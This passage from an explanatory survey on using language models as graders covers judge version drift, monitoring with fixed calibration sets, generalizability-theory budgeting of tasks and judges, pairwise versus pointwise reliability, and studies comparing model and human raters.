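| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same, but QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases. QWK rose when the new version's average score was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away, as its formula would suggest. Correlation changed by at most 0.03, so someone watching only correlation would have missed a 133-point drop.

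Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that updating a judge model can erase the differences between its scores as well as shift their average. They had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no conversion of its scores can recover the differences among those proposals. It still wrote different reasons for each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones.

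Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 test gradings before a switch, with three possible outcomes:

- If more than half of the scores are identical, or the new version hardly separates good responses from flawed ones, don't use it.
- If it reorders responses more than a second grading by the same version would, regrade everything with it or keep the old version.
- If the order is stable but decisions at the pass mark change for more than 10% of responses, convert the scores.

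They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 but still separated sound proposals from flawed ones, and the result met the rule's conditions for conversion. On a larger set, one version passed and the other failed the same proposal in 33% of cases, and conversion reduced this to 19%. Because some disagreements remain, an evaluator shouldn't mix converted and original scores when single decisions matter.

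### Monitoring a judge over time

If a chatbot's average score falls, either its replies have become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two by having the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of responses with known human grades. Because the set is fixed, a lasting shift in its scores must come from the judge. If its scores stay the same while the average for new replies falls, the replies are the more likely cause.

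In Sunkavalli's data, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The difference between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the average difference therefore has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which is too large to detect the 19-point change in Claude Opus; that took about 100 essays.

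A fixed set can't show whether the judge scores new kinds of responses well. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that also has people check about 300 new texts a week, with extra weight on recently added items. At least three people grade them, and the team retunes the judge if it agrees with the graders less than they agree with each other. Retuning was never needed during the system's large online trial.

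A practical routine combines these checks:

1. Use a dated model version where the provider offers one, and record it with the prompt, rubric and settings. A general model name may point to a new version without notice.
2. Set aside responses with human grades that cover the whole scale, and keep them out of the data used to fit the conversion. Choose their number by the smallest shift that would matter.
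3. Have the judge regrade them on a schedule and after any known change, and compare each new score with the old score for the same response.
4. Have people grade a fresh sample of current responses regularly.
5. After a shift, check whether the judge still separates and ranks responses well. If it does, have it regrade the calibration set and fit a new conversion to the existing human grades.

Using a fixed version of the judge helps only while the provider keeps it available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, so evaluators should test a replacement while the old judge still works. On average, fitting a separate shift for each version with 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but a single fit could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

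## Choosing the number of responses, judges and repeated gradings

Anyone comparing several chatbots has to decide how many tasks to give them, how many judges to use, and how many times each judge should grade the same response. Doubling any of these numbers doubles the number of gradings, but the benefits differ. With a single judge, extra tasks eventually stop helping, because that judge's preferences affect every score.

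### Where the variance comes from

*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, predicts the benefit of each option. It divides measurement error by source, whereas classical test theory combines all error into a single term. The evaluator first runs a small study in which several judges grade the same responses, and estimates how much variance comes from each source. The evaluator can then use these estimates to calculate the expected error for any other number of tasks, judges and repeats.

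Suppose every system (a model with a particular prompt and settings) responds once to each task, and every judge grades every response. The scores can then differ for several reasons:

| Source | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| System | One chatbot gives better answers overall | Nothing; this is what the evaluator wants to measure |
| Task, judge, and task × judge | A question is hard for every chatbot, or a judge is severe with all of them | Cancels out in a comparison |
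| System × task | One chatbot is better at medicine and worse at poetry | More tasks |
| System × judge | One judge likes a chatbot's style more than other judges do | More judges |
| System × task × judge | One judge overrates one chatbot's answer to one question | More tasks or judges |
| Repeat | A judge gives the same response a 7 and then an 8 | More tasks, judges or repeats |

The effects of hard tasks and severe judges cancel out in a comparison between systems only if all the systems face the same tasks and judges. Even then, they still affect each system's score, which matters if the evaluator needs the score itself, for example to compare it with a pass mark.

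### Reliability and the smallest detectable difference

For a comparison between systems with T tasks and J judges, the error variance of each system's average score is

error variance = σ²(system × task) ÷ T + σ²(system × judge) ÷ J + σ²(remainder) ÷ (T × J)

The remainder combines the last two rows of the table. Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

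reliability = σ²(system) ÷ (σ²(system) + error variance)

Suppose the system variance is 0.20, the system-by-judge variance is 0.05, the system-by-task variance is 0.60 and the remaining variance is 0.90. With one judge and 30 tasks, the error variance is 0.60/30 + 0.05 + 0.90/30 = 0.10, and reliability is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. Adding tasks shrinks the first and last terms but not the 0.05, so reliability with one judge can't exceed 0.20/0.25 = 0.80.

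The smallest difference between two systems that would be statistically significant is

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 is there because both systems' averages contain error. With one judge and 30 tasks, the result is 0.88 points. The table compares ways to spend 90 gradings per system instead of 30:

| Judges | Tasks | Repeats | Error variance | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference |
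|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 0.080 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Three judges on 30 tasks do slightly better than one judge on unlimited tasks. Repeated gradings help least, even under the second row's best-case assumption that the whole remainder is random variation between gradings.

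If the real difference is 0.88 points, the observed difference will fall below 0.88 about half the time, and the result will not be significant. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the multiplier has to be 2.8 instead of 1.96, so the real difference has to be 1.25 points.

### Ceilings on real benchmarks

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated these variances from 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored the responses of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) from 0 to 5, three times each. The tasks came from three public benchmarks and from a set that Anand built by keeping tasks on which the systems' scores differed widely. (This screened set had a slightly different group of systems.)

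Three of the nine judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge run through a different provider. Anand treats the other six as the main panel because they are the ones an evaluator might choose.

| Tasks | Single-judge ceiling, nine judges | Single-judge ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.80, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.80, from the six |
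|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

(The last two columns assume 30 tasks and three repeats.)

The ceiling depends on the judges because the theory treats each judge as a random draw from a larger group. Judges disagree more when the group includes a weak model, so any one judge's score predicts the others' scores less well. A reliability figure therefore needs a list of the judges it covers.

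Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.80 on MT-Bench, however many tasks are used. The estimated ceiling of 0.798 is too close to 0.80 to support this, since its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The conclusion that more tasks can't raise the ceiling is safer, because it follows from the formula.

These reliabilities would also be lower for systems of similar quality, because of range restriction. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for 15.7% of the score variance on Arena-Hard but only 2.8% on MT-Bench. A single judge misordered pairs of top-ten systems that were adjacent in the true ranking 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to guessing.

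Many published improvements are also small compared with the error. Anand found claims of improvement on MT-Bench in 17 papers. The median improvement was 0.17 points after conversion to a 0-to-5 scale, and all were below 0.54, the smallest detectable difference with the benchmark's 80 tasks and one judge. The claims may still be true. The formula treats the two systems as unrelated, but many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. Judges probably react similarly to both versions, so the error in the difference may be smaller than the formula's estimate.

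Reliability has the same kind of ceiling with human panels. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had added to sentences. Without more raters, no number of sentences would have brought reliability to 0.80. Claude 3 Haiku's rank moved between first and last depending on which rater was left out. On a set of news summaries, Anand found that raters' disagreement about systems was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for model judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd-workers.

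### Changing the scoring protocol

An evaluator may gain more from changing how the judges score than from adding judges. Anand compared the general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own protocol, which has a different prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same 38 systems, 33 tasks and eight judges, MT-Bench's protocol raised the single-judge ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. At 30 tasks, a reliability of 0.80 required 3 judges instead of 18, at no extra cost per grading. Since the prompt, scale and reference answers all changed together, it's unclear which of them helped.

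Near the reliability ceiling, it takes many more tasks to make up for having fewer judges. Under MT-Bench's protocol, two judges reach a reliability of 0.75 with 30 tasks, while one judge needs 77. Three judges reach 0.78 with 30 tasks, while one judge needs 209.

### Pointwise and pairwise reliability

Anand also had four judges compare 12 systems' responses with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 tasks. They saw every pair in both orders and chose a winner. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000, from the 11 systems with complete data). Judges agree much more about which of two responses is better than about what score each deserves.

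The figure is high partly because the systems' win rates varied widely, from 10% to 87%. But without the oldest models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974, depending on which response came first. The pairwise test was also much smaller than the pointwise one and had fewer judges, so the protocol may not explain the whole gap.

A system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when its response came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems, up to 25 points, so subtracting a constant wouldn't remove it. Showing each pair in both orders removes the average effect but doubles the number of gradings. Pointwise grading also has position effects, from the order of the levels and criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging over a few random orders of the levels reduced this error for most models.

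Even with a ceiling near 1, pairwise grading can miss small improvements, because each comparison gives only a win or a loss. With one judge grading each pair in both orders, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 percentage points with 30 tasks and 9.8 with 805. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points.

A win rate also doesn't show the size of each win. Suppose the baseline deserves 5 out of 10 on every task. System A always deserves a 6, and system B deserves a 9 on 60% of tasks and a 4 on the rest. A would rank higher in pairwise grading against the baseline because it wins every comparison and B wins only 60%, even though B's average score is 7 and A's is 6. Evaluators who need to know the size of an improvement still need scores.

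The advantage of pairwise grading may also be smaller when the standard is agreement with people. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that comparisons did better than absolute ratings because of where the ratings fell on the scale, not because comparisons ordered the papers better. The advantage disappeared after recalibration. Anand's ceiling measures how closely another judge would reproduce the ranking, not how well the ranking agrees with people. Adding judges and tasks also doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. On the news summaries, going from one judge and ten tasks to nine judges and 50 tasks raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with experts only from 0.60 to 0.71.

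### The wording of the prompt

The wording of the grading prompt is another source of variance, and a study with only one wording can't measure it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges grade 141 responses from a safety benchmark, using five wordings of the prompt. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the changes mostly cancelled in the average across judges, but they wouldn't cancel with only one judge.

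Differences in judges' severity made up 43.8% of the variance in that average. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many gradings. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times the original number of gradings.

Ignoring differences between judges and between prompt wordings makes confidence intervals too narrow, and the problem gets worse as the sample grows. Messing simulated evaluations using 4,676 comparisons between chatbots, each graded by three judges with five wordings of the prompt. The usual 95% intervals from one judge and one wording worked reasonably well with samples of 100. With samples of 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. The larger samples narrowed the intervals but didn't reduce the difference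 between that judge and wording's average and the overall average.

### Spending a fixed number of gradings

An evaluator can use several judges without increasing the number of gradings by dividing the tasks among them. In the worked example, three judges could each grade ten of the 30 tasks, with the same judge grading every system's response to a given task. The error variance would be 0.60/30 + 0.05/3 + 0.90/30 = 0.067. Reliability would rise from 0.67 to 0.75, the same as one judge would achieve with 90 tasks.

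*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rotation on MT-Bench with five models, which also served as the judges. With five gradings per task, a single judge picked a different winner than the full panel did 51% of the time. This fell to 33% with a randomly chosen judge for each response, 27% with all five judges grading the same response, and 20% with rotation. These figures use the panel's own average as the standard, and rotation doesn't remove any bias that all five judges share.

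Anand calculated the best way to split a budget, assuming that every grading costs the same. On MT-Bench, the best split for 120 gradings per system was 30 tasks and four judges, and for 1,080 it was 108 tasks and ten judges. At every budget, it was best for each judge to grade each response only once. The judges should be different models, preferably from different companies. Running the same model through two providers added almost no independent information, and open models from different families disagreed about twice as much as models from the same family.

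Repeats are more useful when a single response's score matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges graded the same responses 50 times, and the intraclass correlation between gradings was 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o mini. Averaging three gradings would raise GPT-4o mini's figure to about 0.80. Evaluators also need some repeats to measure the random variation, and should check that each repeat is a new grading. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats were at first stored copies of the earlier answer, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

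### Separating the effects with a regression

Variance components show how much judges disagree about systems, but not which judge favours which system or why. A regression can estimate these effects separately. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, build one up a term at a time. Their models use different combinations of these terms:

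φ = overall level + judge + system + (judge × system) + task + (judge × task) + slope × length

When scores are rubric levels, φ is a position on a hidden continuous scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into levels, so a φ between the third and fourth cutpoints means a score of 4. The regression estimates the cutpoints along with its other parameters, so it doesn't have to assume that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

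The judge term measures each judge's severity, and the system term measures each system's quality after allowing for that severity. The judge × system term shows whether a judge favours a particular system, such as one built on the same model as the judge. With many judges, the regression can treat human and model judges as two groups, each with its own average and spread. The estimate for a judge with only a few gradings is then closer to its group's average, which limits the effect of chance.

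For pairwise grading, φ becomes the log-odds that the first response wins, and the length term uses the difference in length. Suppose two responses are equally good, one is 200 tokens longer, and a judge's slope is 0.3 per 100 tokens. The log-odds are 0.6, so the longer response wins 65% of the time. If one chatbot always writes longer responses, this bias would raise its simple win rate even if its responses were no better.

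Controlling for length can also remove real differences in quality, because a complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. In Lin's examination study, longer answers to the same question tended to get higher scores from every judge. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's and scored no higher on average, so the judges were probably rewarding completeness. If a model judge's scores rise more steeply with length than human graders' scores do, the difference is evidence of a bias towards length.

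The regression can also explain a low agreement statistic. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Krippendorff's α was below zero, but it rose substantially once they removed each grader's severity from the predicted scores. The graders disagreed mostly about how strict to be rather than which responses were better. The examples show what the method can find, but because they all use simulated data, they don't show how large these biases are in practice.

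### Human and model raters on the same essays

Low variation in severity doesn't guarantee reliable scores. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses the theory to compare students instead of systems. Two trained people and seven models scored 120 texts by 30 students of Chinese, who each wrote two stories and two emails for tasks from the AP Chinese exam, an American exam for university credit.

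The models differed less in average severity than the two people did. Severity variance was 0.036 for models and 0.091 for people on stories, and 0.000 and 0.096 on emails. But the models were less consistent about which student had done better on which task. The remaining variance, which includes this inconsistency, was 0.311 for models and 0.068 for people on stories, and 0.396 and 0.088 on emails. With two raters and two tasks of each kind, reliability was therefore lower for models (0.71) than for people (0.81).

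Adding a second rater improved reliability most, and adding a third helped little. One person and two models gave more reliable scores than three models. But for emails, one person and one model did better than one person and two models, because a simple average gives the two models together twice as much weight as the person. These results are rough because they come from only 30 students and two human raters.

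### Why estimates of the judge's share differ

Judge identity explained 0.2% of the score variance in Lin's study and 16.7% in Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading. The AP Chinese shares below come from the published variances.

| Study | Responses | Judges | Help for the judge | Judge's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Exam answers in eight subjects | Two models at three effort levels | Official answers to most questions, criteria | 0.2% |
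| Sunkavalli | Portuguese practice essays | 12 models from four providers | Criteria | 16.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Stories in Chinese | Seven models from three companies | Criteria, graded samples | 3.5% |
| Song and colleagues | Emails in Chinese | The same seven | Criteria, graded samples | 0% |

The judges' share of the variation in scores can be small because the judges are equally severe or because the responses vary a lot. Lin's answers ranged from wrong to perfect, which makes any judge effect look smaller. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Lin's judges also differed less in severity. The standard deviation of their average scores was about 1.1% of full marks, compared with 6.4% in Sunkavalli's study.

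Reference answers have the best experimental support. Removing the official answers lowered the ICC between Lin's judges. But the ICC combines severity with other disagreement, so this doesn't show that severity alone would have risen to near 16.7%. Official answers also aren't essential, since the AP Chinese tasks had a low share without a single correct answer. The graded samples may have helped in a similar way there by showing every model what each score looks like.

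The choice of judges probably matters too. Lin's six judges were two models at different levels of reasoning effort, which hardly changed their severity. Sunkavalli's 12 models included six versions of Claude. Their average scores imply that those six alone would give judge identity a share of about 9% if nothing else changed, so the mix of providers explains some of the 16.7%, but not most of it. Lin also tried two larger models from the same two companies, and the standard deviation across all 12 configurations was only 1.2% of full marks.

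The share of variance due to judges depends on the type of task, even when the judges are the same. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), judge identity explained 8.7% of the variance overall, but 43.8% on summaries and as little as 0.6% on another task. Many of the responses were reference texts, which probably differed little in quality, and this would increase the judges' share. Judges don't always differ more on essays. On the AP Chinese texts, they hardly differed in average severity, but their severity varied with the task. One model might be strict on the first email and lenient on the second. If the students had written only one email each, this variation would have looked like a difference between judges and made up about 14% of the variance.

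Other explanations remain untested. Lin's judges were newer than Sunkavalli's, and newer models may have more similar standards. Lin's answers also averaged 87% of full marks, which leaves a lenient judge little room to give higher marks. Sunkavalli notes that the way the study sampled its essays also affects the shares. A direct test would have the same 12 models grade both essays and short answers, with and without reference answers and graded samples.

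An evaluator shouldn't plan a new project around either figure. Messing recommends a small pilot with the judges, prompts and kinds of task that the evaluator will use. In one of Messing's tests, a pilot an eighth the size of the full study led to broadly the same advice about what to add.
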